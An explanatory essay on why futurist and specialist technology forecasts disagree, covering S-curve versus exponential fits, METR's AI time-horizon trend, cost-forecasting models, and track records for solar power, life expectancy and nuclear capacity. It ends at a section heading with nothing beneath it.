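# Reconciling futurist and disciplinary forecasts of technology: methods and difficulties

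## What are futurist and disciplinary forecasts?

Technology forecasting tries to work out what a technology will be able to do, by when, and with what consequences. As an organised practice, it dates from after the Second World War. Rejeski and Olson's *Has Futurism Failed?* traces it to RAND, a think tank that the US Air Force created to plan for weapons decades ahead. There, Herman Kahn developed scenarios, which were plausible stories of the future that made military planners examine their assumptions. In 1964, two other RAND researchers published a forecast that pooled the conclusions of more than a hundred experts.

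Most forecasts that look decades ahead are either futurist or disciplinary. A futurist forecast extends a long-run trend across fields to predict radical consequences. The trend is usually exponential, meaning that the quantity doubles at regular intervals. Specialists make disciplinary forecasts using their own field's models, data and standards of evidence. These forecasts are usually more cautious, and they often put the same development decades later or give no date.

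*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the inventor Ray Kurzweil treats the steady doubling of computing power on microchips (Moore's law) as part of a much longer acceleration, and predicts that human and machine intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s. The economist Daron Acemoglu, using the tools of his own field, deliberately limited his forecast for artificial intelligence (AI) to ten years. He doubted that anyone could forecast AI's effect on research productivity further out, and he expected much less from the technology than even the milder sceptics do.

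The labels describe methods, and a person's profession is a poor guide to which method they will use, since specialists have sometimes extrapolated as freely as any futurist. In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, predicted that uranium would heat and light ordinary houses and that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power cars. None of this existed yet, but he called the obstacles "difficulties of detail". Brown and Duguid (2001) retell this story in *Don't Count Society Out* and add that in 1974 nuclear energy experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century. There were about 100.

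Futurist methods can also produce cautious forecasts. Theodore Modis, one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics, extends long-run trends for a living, as Kurzweil does, but his forecasts are cautious. He believes he has fitted more logistic curves than anyone else. (A logistic curve starts out like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling.) Fisher and Severini instead classify participants by their conclusions, separating "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, from "skeptics", who doubt it. This places Modis on the sceptical side, although his method is close to Kurzweil's.

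### How the gap became a problem for governments

In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) accepted without question the futurists' dates for genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and asked what people should do if those dates were right.

Joy had not always believed these forecasts. As a microprocessor designer, he had expected Moore's law to reach physical limits in about 2010, and conversations with physicists had convinced him that nanotechnology, which means engineering at the scale of molecules, might not work, or at least not soon. Both were disciplinary judgements. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics built from individual molecules had become practical, and Joy changed his mind about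 both. He now thought Moore's law could continue for another thirty years. That would make machines in 2030 a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and an intelligent robot seemed possible by then. He also thought it quite likely that within twenty years there would be a breakthrough to "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost any product cheaply.

The weak step in this forecast is the one from computing power to intelligence. Joy partly conceded this when he wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine when he designed software, and that in his experience people overestimate their abilities as designers. He took this as a reason to expect the future to go badly, but it is at least as good a reason to expect intelligent machines to arrive later than forecast.

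Joy feared self-replication because an engineered organism or a molecular machine that copies itself can become many, whereas a bomb goes off once. He also thought small groups could misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, without the rare materials or large facilities that nuclear weapons had required. He concluded that nobody could build defensive shields in time, or that the shields would be as dangerous as what they guarded against. The only alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous lines of development and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

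On 13 April, John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, published a reply, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). They accepted that the technologies deserved serious thought but objected to the way Joy had forecast them. They argued that he looked only at technology and left out society. Futurists of the 1950s had promised a small nuclear plant in every home, but protest movements, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties then drastically slowed the growth of nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable barely a year before Joy wrote. Since then, consumers had begun boycotts and the seed company Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds.

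Their other complaint was about arithmetic. Futurologists, they wrote, tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if everything after the first step were trivial. Computer simulations at Xerox's own laboratory had shown that molecular machines were feasible in theory, but nobody had set out in any detail how to get from a simulation to a working system. They were just as doubtful about robots, which in their view could not learn in any significant way and were nowhere near the common sense or language of a five-year-old. (Machines have since learned to hold a conversation, so that part of the forecast did not last.)

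The argument about society is good against Langer's nuclear households but weaker against Joy. Protesters and regulators can stop utilities from building reactors, but they cannot make reactors impossible, and Joy feared accidents and small groups, for which one working device in one laboratory might be enough. In their longer 2001 version, Brown and Duguid partly answer this objection. They point out that self-replicating machines would at first survive only in carefully controlled artificial surroundings, which people could deny them, and that laboratories watch one another closely. They argue that technology and society "co-evolve", each shaping the other from the start. These points make Joy's catastrophe less likely, but they don't establish when a laboratory will be able to build the device.

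Joy's essay had little effect on policy. The US Congress had already closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which studied emerging technologies for it, five years earlier. But the essay raised the question of how a government should act when it cannot tell which timeline to believe.

James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Hartford, answered that the timeline matters less than it seems. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), he estimated that self-replicating nanorobots were several decades away and called hostile machine minds the most speculative threat. He still wanted international regulation in place before any of these threats emerged, because even a slight chance of such a great catastrophe should be taken seriously. He rejected relinquishment because states have never managed to completely ban a technology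 with valuable peaceful uses, and a ban would also stop the research that defenders need. But reasoning from the size of the harm applies to every imaginable catastrophe, and a government with a limited budget still has to decide which to prepare for first.

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who works on emerging technologies, wrote in an article excerpted on his blog with Allen (Wallach and Allen, 2012, *Wallach Article on Law, Ethics and Robotics*) that if discovery continues at its present pace, there may be plenty of opportunities to devise new ways of steering research, but if the pace is truly accelerating, foresight and planning become much more pressing. In *A Dangerous Master*, Wallach (2015) contrasted the claim of exponential progress towards superhuman machines with the scepticism of most scholars, who remember earlier predictions that failed and expect complexity to slow progress.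 He counted himself a "friendly skeptic", but still called the actual speed of acceleration "the central issue" in judging whether existing oversight is adequate.

Wallach cites David Collingridge's 1980 observation that a technology is easiest to control early, when nobody yet knows what harm it will do, and is often too entrenched to change by the time the harm is clear. Wallach thinks this is too stark, because there are usually moments in between when a small intervention can change the technology's course. But someone has to recognise those moments, and people who expect different timelines will look for them in different decades.

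### What exactly does a forecast date?

A forecast can put a date on at least three things. The first is a capability, meaning what the technology can do at its best. The second is diffusion, the technology's spread into use across firms, households and institutions. The third is an effect on society, such as lost jobs, faster growth or new kinds of accident. These can come decades apart, and some capabilities never spread.

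Many apparent disagreements come from comparing one of these with another. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find this in much of the dispute over when AI will match human abilities. The same is true of Joy and his critics. Joy expected the breakthrough to assemblers within twenty years, while Brown and Duguid wrote that useful nanotechnological systems were "probably decades away". Both forecasts would have been correct if the breakthrough had come in year twenty and useful products in year thirty. Kurzweil and Acemoglu could also both be right, at least on the dates, since a technology may do little for productivity in its first ten years and a great deal in the next ten.

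Careful forecasters also give probabilities instead of a single date. The median is the year by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened, so a median of 2047 leaves a 50% chance that it happens later or never. A group's forecast may be the average of its members' probabilities or the median of their medians, and the choice can change the result.

Such forecasts are easy to misread without the probability attached to them and the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 it collected forecasts from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Those who answered the question about all human tasks gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would do every one better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Quoting only the 2047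 date omits the 10% chance they gave to 2027. The forecasts also depended on wording, since the 50% point was 17 years away when respondents named the year for a given probability, but 34 years away when they named the probability for a given year.

Other respondents were asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and their 50% point was 2116, 69 years later. Both questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so both asked about capability, and an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The wording therefore gives no reason to read the gap as the time between capability and diffusion, though Sarma and colleagues come close to doing so when they write that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what explains the gap. It may be an effect of framing, since the respondents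 who judged occupations had first thought about particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver. Or they may have had adoption in mind despite the instruction. Either way, defining a question clearly does not guarantee that people will answer it as defined.

The same caution applies when comparing surveys. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a later exercise in which the forecasters' median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030, seventeen years before the researchers' date. But the forecasters' question covered only cognitive tasks, while the researchers' also covered physical work.

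Clarifying the targets will not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines after agreeing on definitions.

### What could it mean to mediate between them?

People who call for mediation between futurists and specialists may want any of three things, and a method that works for one can be useless for another.

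Finding out who is right means testing the reasoning and track record behind each forecast, which is hard because long-range forecasts cannot be checked for decades. Technical knowledge helps less than one might expect. Fisher and Severini point out that a detailed understanding of present AI does not show for certain what a still hypothetical system will be like. Grace and colleagues similarly concede that their respondents, who are experts in AI research, may have no particular skill in forecasting.

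Or they may want to combine the forecasts to make a decision, which does not require proving anyone right. Averaging the dates is often a bad way to do this. Suppose that a ministry gives equal weight to 2030 and 2080 for some dangerous capability. The average is 2055, which neither side believes, and a plan built around it would be twenty-five years too late or too early. It is better to look for measures that make sense on both forecasts. Rubin (2020), in *Beneficial Precaution*, recommends steps that would soften a crisis if it came and would bring benefits, or cost little, if it did not. His model is climate change. By his account, specialists disagreed about it for about three decades, during which governments could have been building mass transit and renewable energy that were worth having anyway. In case machines take most jobs, he proposes retraining, more money for the arts, and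 schooling that prepares people for leisure as well as work. The approach works only where such measures exist. Relinquishment in Joy's sense is not one of them, because it would be very costly if the cautious forecast turned out to be right.

The remaining task is to watch for events that settle the disagreement. Futurists and specialists who cannot agree on a date may still agree on what each would expect to see first. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that planners should revise their longer timelines once AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own. This method requires the least of the two sides, but it helps only if the signs appear early enough to act on. Joy doubted that they would. The last step to the atomic bomb had been large and hard, but he thought uncontrolled self-replication might arrive as suddenly as the news of the first cloned mammal.

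## Why can the same data support both forecasts?

Forecasters who agree on definitions can still predict dates decades apart, partly because exponential and logistic curves look nearly the same early in growth. Early data can therefore fit both the futurists' expectation that the trend will continue and the specialists' expectation that it will reach a limit.

Take a quantity that starts at N0 and grows at rate r, so that the exponential curve reaches E = N0·e^(rt) after t years. The logistic curve with the same start and growth rate slows as it approaches its ceiling K. Its value divided by E is

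1 / (1 + (E − N0)/K)

When N0 is negligible, only the ratio of E to K matters. The table below starts where the exponential reaches a tenth of the ceiling.

| Further doublings | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 K | 0.09 K |
| 1 | 0.20 K | 0.17 K |
| 2 | 0.40 K | 0.29 K |
| 4 | 1.60 K | 0.62 K |
| 7 | 12.80 K | 0.93 K |

At first the curves differ by 9%, which is within ordinary measurement error. Four doublings later the exponential is at 1.6 times the logistic curve's ceiling, and after seven the two forecasts differ by a factor of almost fourteen. Comparing growth rates instead of levels doesn't help much, because in the first row of the table, a technology that once improved by 40% a year would still be improving by about 36% on the logistic curve.

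The comparison is harder with real data, because forecasters don't know the growth rate either and adjust it to fit. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to cumulative US oil production. The exponential fitted the data from 1859 to 1951 about as well as the logistic did, and by 1951 production had reached around 20% of the ceiling he estimated.

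### Why fitted ceilings tend to be too low

Three perfect measurements are enough to fix a logistic curve, including its ceiling, but Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* why this is little use in practice. Early data mostly reflect the growth rate and contain very little information about what will eventually slow the growth, so a small amount of noise leaves the ceiling almost undetermined. The real process may also not be logistic. They construct one that grows as a pure exponential until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Before that halfway point, even unlimited perfect data would be the same for every possible ceiling. Similarly, if enthusiasts buy a new product first and behave differently from everyone else, their purchases contain no information about how many other people will follow.

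Forecasters who fit a logistic curve anyway tend to place its midpoint, where growth stops accelerating, close to the present, and so put the ceiling at roughly twice the current level. Sandberg and his co-authors blame this mistake for a long series of predictions that world oil production was about to peak, and for early forecasts that COVID-19 would soon subside. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, describes a study of 35,000 fits to simulated data, which produced tables of how uncertain the ceiling is at each stage of growth. It also warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their settings allow, and that noisier data make this worse. It recommends trying several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, advice that Sandberg and colleagues credit to Modis.

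So a sceptic who fits an S-curve and finds that the slowdown is just beginning has learned very little, as has a futurist who finds that an exponential fits well. Information about the upper limit has to come from outside the data series. For instance, an epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, so its forecaster knows an upper limit before the first case. Disciplinary knowledge is most valuable for identifying such limits, provided that the specialists really know them.

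Researchers have already had this argument about the best-known trend in AI. METR, a research non-profit, estimates the time horizon of each leading AI system, which is how long a skilled human would take on software tasks that the system completes in half its attempts. METR reported in 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 systems and found a midpoint of 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Their curve fitted the figures much more closely than METR's exponential. They concede that the comparison is unfair, since METR had fitted the logarithms of the figures, which gives early, small values as much weight as recent, large ones.

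METR kept adding systems to its plot until May 2026, and the plot still shows exponential growth, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). A logistic curve can at most double after its midpoint, but at METR's pace time horizons roughly triple in eleven months, so June 2025 was too early a date for the midpoint. This is the usual error of placing the turning point close to the present, and it doesn't show that there is no turning point.

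### Does the overall trend level off too?

Kurzweil (2001) gives a futurist answer to the S-curve in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He agrees that every particular technology levels off, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he argues that when one method approaches its limits, another takes over, so the sequence as a whole stays exponential. His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculating machines, from the electromechanical devices of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. The doubling time for calculations per second per dollar fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by the time he wrote.

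Kurzweil offers a mechanism as well as a chart. He assumes that the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power available. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which is the definition of exponential growth. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, growth is faster still. Everything depends on the second assumption, that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. If each advance takes more computing than the last, the same equations give growth that is slower than exponential. (The dispute over AI systems that speed up AI research turns on a similar assumption.)

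Some critics compare the growth of technology to that of rabbits in Australia, which slowed as they filled the continent. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process creates its own resources, since each generation of tools helps to build the next. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit, but in his models technology doesn't reach it this century.

Modis objects that the sequence has a ceiling too. He argues that small S-curves add up to a large one, which also saturates. He cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which took three centuries and came in four phases, and the building of Italy's railways, which came in three waves. Both examples favor his argument, because the number of stable elements and the amount of land in Italy are limited. They show that a succession of S-curves can level off, but not whether computing has a ceiling close enough to matter for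 a forecast about this century.

Kurzweil takes the shortening intervals between one technology and the next as a sign of acceleration, while Modis takes them as a sign that the large curve is nearing its end, because he holds that life cycles are longest in the middle of that curve and become shorter again as it saturates. The intervals alone therefore can't show which forecast is right. The size of the steps is more informative, because on Modis's account each new technology should eventually add less than the one before it, while on Kurzweil's it should multiply performance by at least as much as the one before.

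A theorem in the study by Ge and colleagues makes the disagreement more precise. It concerns the product of several logistic curves that level off one after another. The product grows exponentially at first, and then its growth rate drops each time a component saturates. With three equal components, the growth rate falls to two thirds of its initial value, then to one third, then to zero. Kurzweil's forecast therefore requires new components to keep arriving, while Modis expects them to run out or become weaker. Tracking the percentage growth of overall performance across several changes of technology would help test the two forecasts. Spending should ideally be held constant, since a trend that depends on growing budgets will end when budgets stop growing. Evidence that a successor was already improving quickly before the old method reached its limits would also favour Kurzweil.

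When Ge and his co-authors applied this idea to AI, with one curve for the basic models and one for the training that teaches them to reason step by step, their forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026, two months after METR's plot ended, and then flattened. They say the main question is whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come, and that answering it requires knowledge of the field.

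Modis tried to test the overall trend directly. He gathered 302 major events from timelines, most of them other people's, and grouped them into 28 milestones running from the big bang to the internet. He then fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the change each milestone brought. The exponential put the next milestone in 2009 and four more by 2021, while the logistic put the next one in 2033. Writing in 2012, he saw no candidate for 2009 and took this as evidence for the logistic. I think it is generous to call this a measurement, because the result depends on what counts as a milestone and one of the timelines consisted of Modis's own guesses. He also admits that people remember recent events better than remote ones, which could produce the whole pattern. When another critic extended Kurzweil's own milestone chart, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" in *Response to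 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*.

Modis's narrower forecasts are easier to check. Using data up to 1988, he predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all deaths in the United States, and by 1995 it more or less had. He also wrote that American internet use had reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population, but more than nine in ten Americans now use the internet.

### How can an extrapolation state its own uncertainty?

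Another approach is to stop arguing about the true shape of the curve and ask how wrong simple extrapolations have usually been. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, do this for the cost of technologies. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

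In an ordinary trend model, costs return to the trend line after a bad year. In a random walk, the shock is permanent because each year starts from where the last one ended, so forecast errors accumulate.

Suppose that a forecaster has estimated the drift from m yearly changes, and that the shocks have a typical size, or volatility, of s. The variance of the error in log cost t years ahead is then roughly

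s²(t + t²/m)

The first term comes from the accumulated shocks. The second arises because the forecaster knows the drift only approximately, and the effect of a small error in the yearly rate grows with every year of the forecast. The second term is larger when t is greater than m, meaning that the forecast reaches further into the future than the data reach into the past, as many futurist forecasts do.

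Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by using it to forecast, from past dates, costs that were already known. Of 66 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, solar panels and beer, they kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Using only six years of data for each forecast, they could make 8,212 forecasts, and they used the 6,391 that looked no more than 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and a version of the model that allows for this matched the errors well. At the longest horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast, though there were few data at those horizons.

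Their estimates for solar panels are a drift of −0.10 a year and a volatility of 0.15. Suppose that a forecaster has 20 yearly changes and looks 10 years ahead. The central forecast is e^(−1), or 37% of today's cost. The variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/20) = 0.34, so the standard deviation is 0.58, and the range of one standard deviation either side runs from about 21% to 66% of today's cost. Correcting for runs of good and bad years widens this range to about 17% to 80%. With that correction, there is roughly one chance in ten that the cost will not have fallen at all.

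This is a big improvement on drawing a single line through a chart. The record includes trends that bent or broke, so the error bars already reflect them, and forecasters don't have to decide in advance whether the curve is exponential or logistic. The weakness is that Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 technologies that had shown no clear improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the start of that record could not have known which ones to drop, so the error bars are probably too narrow for a young technology whose progress is still in doubt.

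### Does time lower costs, or production?

Extrapolating by date treats progress as if it depended only on time. Moore's law does this in its general form, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft, cost instead falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. People often attribute this to learning by doing.

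Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, again by forecasting from past dates. Wright's law did best and Moore's was close behind. One of the other formulas, which combined the two, fitted past data well and then forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison. (The close fit of the logistic curve to METR's figures deserves the same suspicion.)

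The two laws perform alike because production of most of these technologies also grew exponentially. If cost falls at a rate of 0.10 a year while cumulative production grows at 0.20, then cost is proportional to production raised to the power −0.10/0.20, which is Wright's law with an exponent of −0.5. Each doubling of production then cuts the cost by 29%. A doubling takes about three and a half years, and Moore's law gives the same 29% fall over that time. As long as production keeps growing steadily, cost data cannot distinguish between the two laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise finds only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and reports that when one law's forecast is wrong, the other's is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Because the two laws tend to make similar errors, agreement between their forecasts is only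 weak evidence for either.

The difference matters a great deal to a government. If Moore's law is the real cause, the government can wait for the technology to become cheap. If Wright's law is, buying more of the technology lowers its price sooner, and a ban or boycott slows progress as well as sales. Brown and Duguid's argument about society would then apply even to falling costs. But the most informative cases would be technologies whose production shrank for a long time, and the database has almost none.

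Wright's law also gives no dates without a forecast of production. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of reaching orbit, projects that the price of launching a kilogram will fall from about $3,800 today to $1,600 at the end of this decade and $300 in 2040. Its central case assumes that payload to orbit will keep growing by 13.3% a year, the average since 2010. If payload grows more slowly, prices will reach these levels later, even if Wright's law continues to hold.

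### From a price to a capability

Even if both sides accept the cost forecast, including its error bars, they can still disagree completely about when a machine will be able to do something, because predicting capability from price requires a further assumption.

Kurzweil connects the trend in computing costs to machine intelligence by estimating the computing power of the human brain. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and gets 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. On his trend, $1,000 would buy that much computing in about 2023. He correctly points out that a large error in this estimate hardly affects the date. If computing power doubles every year, an estimate that is a thousand times too low delays the date by only about ten years. But this applies only to the hardware. Kurzweil himself calls hardware "a necessary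 but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence, and expects the software to come largely from scanning the brain and copying its design. A chart of computing costs doesn't show how long that will take. A neuroscientist could therefore accept every point on his chart and still forecast machine intelligence fifty years later than he does, without either of them misusing the data.

Forecasters can shorten the chain by extrapolating a measure of capability itself, as METR does. This method is better because it removes the guess about brains, but some of the problem remains in the units. When Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,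 although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the plot. The tasks also come with written instructions and a program that scores the result. To predict from a one-month time horizon when AI will be able to do a software engineer's job, a forecaster has to assume that success on such tasks carries over to work where nobody has written the instructions yet.

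## Which kind of forecast has been right in the past?

Backtests on cost records, like those of Farmer and Lafond, show how accurately a formula would have predicted past costs. They don't cover the forecasts that governments and companies relied on, in which people chose what to extrapolate and what to ignore. Many of those forecasts can now be checked, and neither side has a clearly better record. Extrapolators easily beat specialists on the cost of solar power and, for most of a century, on life expectancy. But on nuclear power, an official body forecast very rapid growth and was wrong by a factor of ten.

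### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes scenarios of the world's energy supply in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) summarises a review of the 1993 to 2022 editions, which found that even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated the growth of solar power, although the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that in the main scenario of the 2018 outlook, annual installations of solar panels fell steadily to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035. The world was already installing about 100 GW a year, and by 2024 it was installing more than 500 GW.

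Energy models were wrong about costs in a similar way. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compared 2,905 model projections with what happened between 2010 and 2020. The projections had solar costs falling by 2.6% a year on average, and none had them falling by as much as 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Solar power in 2020 cost a fifth of what it had in 2010, while the average projection would have left it at three quarters. Extrapolating the long-run decline that Farmer and Lafond estimated, about 10% a year, would still have underestimated the fall, but it would have come far closer than any of the models.

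Models that wrongly assume clean technology will stay expensive also overestimate the cost of a fast transition. Way and colleagues used cost trends instead and found that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save the world trillions of dollars, before counting any benefit to the climate.

The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts, according to Carbon Brief's *'Profound shifts' underway in energy system, says IEA World Energy Outlook*, and the agency's head, Fatih Birol, says the same in PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar*. This defence has some merit. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains that the main scenario of 2018 assumed governments would keep their existing policies and renew them when they expired. If governments then do more, the scenario has not failed. But the defence doesn't explain why the scenarios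 with ambitious climate policies were also too low, or why installations should shrink under constant policy while panels keep getting cheaper. The scenarios were also too low for almost thirty years, and if the agency had only been exploring possibilities, some should have been too high.

The IEA does publish forecasts in a separate series on renewable energy. In the October 2025 edition, it expects about 4,600 GW of new renewable capacity between 2025 and 2030, almost 80% of it solar. That is more than 600 GW of solar a year, so the agency no longer expects a decline.

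Extrapolation has predicted the amount of solar power less accurately than its cost. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, when it supplied about 0.22% of the world's primary energy (energy as it comes from nature, before conversion into electricity or motion). On that trend it would supply 20% in 2027. They called this only an extrapolation and gave it no error bars. The same trend implies 7% or 8% for 2024, but the actual share was roughly 3% on the same accounting, because growth had slowed to a little under 30% a year. Official scenarios, by contrast, had predicted too little solar power.

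### Life expectancy

Demographers have often argued that life expectancy was close to its maximum. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin put the limit below 65 years, although life expectancy in New Zealand had already passed 65. Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* plots a century of such limits. On average, a population exceeded each limit within five years of publication.

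Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, compared proposed ceilings on life expectancy with a simple trend. They took the highest female life expectancy in any country for each year since 1840, and found that this record had risen by three months per year for 160 years. They argued that the apparent levelling off in particular countries was an illusion, created as laggards caught up and leaders fell behind. Vaupel said in the Los Angeles Times article *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says* that the rise had been so linear that it was likely to continue. Pension planners had good reason to take the finding seriously, and Ronald Lee, a demographer who advised the US Social Security Administration, said it would make him look at things differently.

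Linear extrapolation of life expectancy was also more accurate than the futurists' forecasts. Kurzweil assumed that a steady trend would accelerate. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be growing by more than a year every year. Record life expectancy never rose nearly that fast.

More recently, record life expectancy has risen more slowly than the old trend. Japanese women held the record in 2000, at about 84.6 years. The trend would have taken them to about 89 by 2019, before the pandemic, but they reached only 87.5. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, Olshansky and colleagues (2024) studied the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, together with Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains in life expectancy slowed overall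 from 1990 to 2019. They consider it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men will live to 100 this century unless medicine can slow ageing.

Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries. It rose by almost half a year with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. The paper forecasts gains 37% to 52% smaller for people born between 1939 and 2000. Most of these people are still alive, so this result is partly an extrapolation too, although six forecasting methods all predict the slowdown.

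The reason for the slowdown is fairly clear. More than half of it comes from deaths before the age of five, which fell enormously in the early twentieth century and are now so rare in rich countries that they can hardly fall further. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, a French reassessment of Oeppen and Vaupel's data, had already argued that the pace was never constant. Life expectancy rose faster while medicine was defeating infectious diseases than during the later progress against heart disease.

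This doesn't prove the ceilings right, since life expectancy is still rising, though more slowly, and Dublin's figure is now more than twenty years too low. But specialists who studied the ages at which people died had a sound reason to expect a slowdown, which extending the straight line could not have predicted, though they couldn't say when it would come.

### Nuclear power

The best-known failed forecast in energy is the one for nuclear capacity in 2000 that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, made in 1974. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* gives the revised 1974 estimates as 3,600 GW "most likely" and 5,300 GW at most. People often quote the forecast as 4,450 GW, and WISE Paris and Greenpeace's *World Nuclear industry Status Report 1992* attributes that figure to the agency. It is exactly halfway between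 the two estimates, which is probably where it came from. It is fairer to judge the agency by the 3,600 GW estimate, because the maximum was a hypothetical case meant to show how much uranium and enrichment the world might need if every constraint peculiar to nuclear power disappeared within ten years.

The world had 350 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000, so even the fairer figure was ten times too high. It also exceeded the total capacity of all the world's power stations, which was 3,165 GW. The agency had overestimated both total capacity, by a factor of nearly three, and nuclear's share of it, which it expected to be close to 40% but was 11%.

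The forecast assumed that nuclear capacity would grow by 16% a year for the next 25 years, well below the roughly 29% a year between 1965 and 1975, so it was more than a naive extrapolation. Goodman and Krymm drew on national experts, government plans and field surveys in developing countries. They also argued that nuclear power made economic sense. After the price of oil quadrupled in 1973–74, fuel for a nuclear plant cost at most a quarter as much as fuel oil per unit of electricity, and they calculated that the savings would pay back the extra cost of building a nuclear plant within three or four years. Their methods were largely disciplinary, but their underlying assumptions were futurist. They expected electricity demand to keep growing much as before and a young technology to take most of the new market.

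Goodman and Krymm even listed most of what went wrong, including licensing, public opposition, construction delays and the difficulty of raising capital, and they pointed out how unstable earlier forecasts had been. In 1962 American forecasters expected the United States to have 40 GW of nuclear capacity in 1980. By 1971 they expected 151 GW, and by 1974 they expected 102 GW. All of North America had 56 GW in 1980, so the oldest forecast was the closest. Yet Goodman and Krymm concluded that nuclear stations would probably generate more than half of the world's electricity by the turn of the century. In *Nuclear Power, Safety and Environment*, Eklund, the agency's director general, similarly expected half of all generating capacity to be nuclear by then.

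The IAEA lowered its estimates as the date approached. The later figures in the table come from the IAEA's *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power* (2007).

| Year of the estimate | Nuclear capacity expected in 2000 (GW) |
|---|---|
| 1974 | 3,600 |
| 1980 | 1,030–1,650 |
| 1985 | 502–702 |
| 1990 | 404–430 |
| 1995 | 367–375 |
| Actual | 350 |

Even the low end of every range was too high. From 1985 the agency based its low estimates mainly on plants already under construction or firmly planned, but utilities abandoned many of them. North America had 94 reactors under construction in 1980, and over the next fifteen years the number in operation rose by only 51.

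The IAEA also says that its projections "are not forecasts", so both energy agencies give the same defence for opposite errors. After two decades of disappointment, some specialists became too pessimistic about nuclear power. According to the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*, the IEA projected in 2000 that the world would have 323 GW in 2020, and it had about 390. (The University of Technology Sydney's *IEA World Energy Outlook a critical review* (2020) nevertheless finds the agency's outlooks too optimistic about nuclear power.)

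### Why do scores for the same predictions differ so much?

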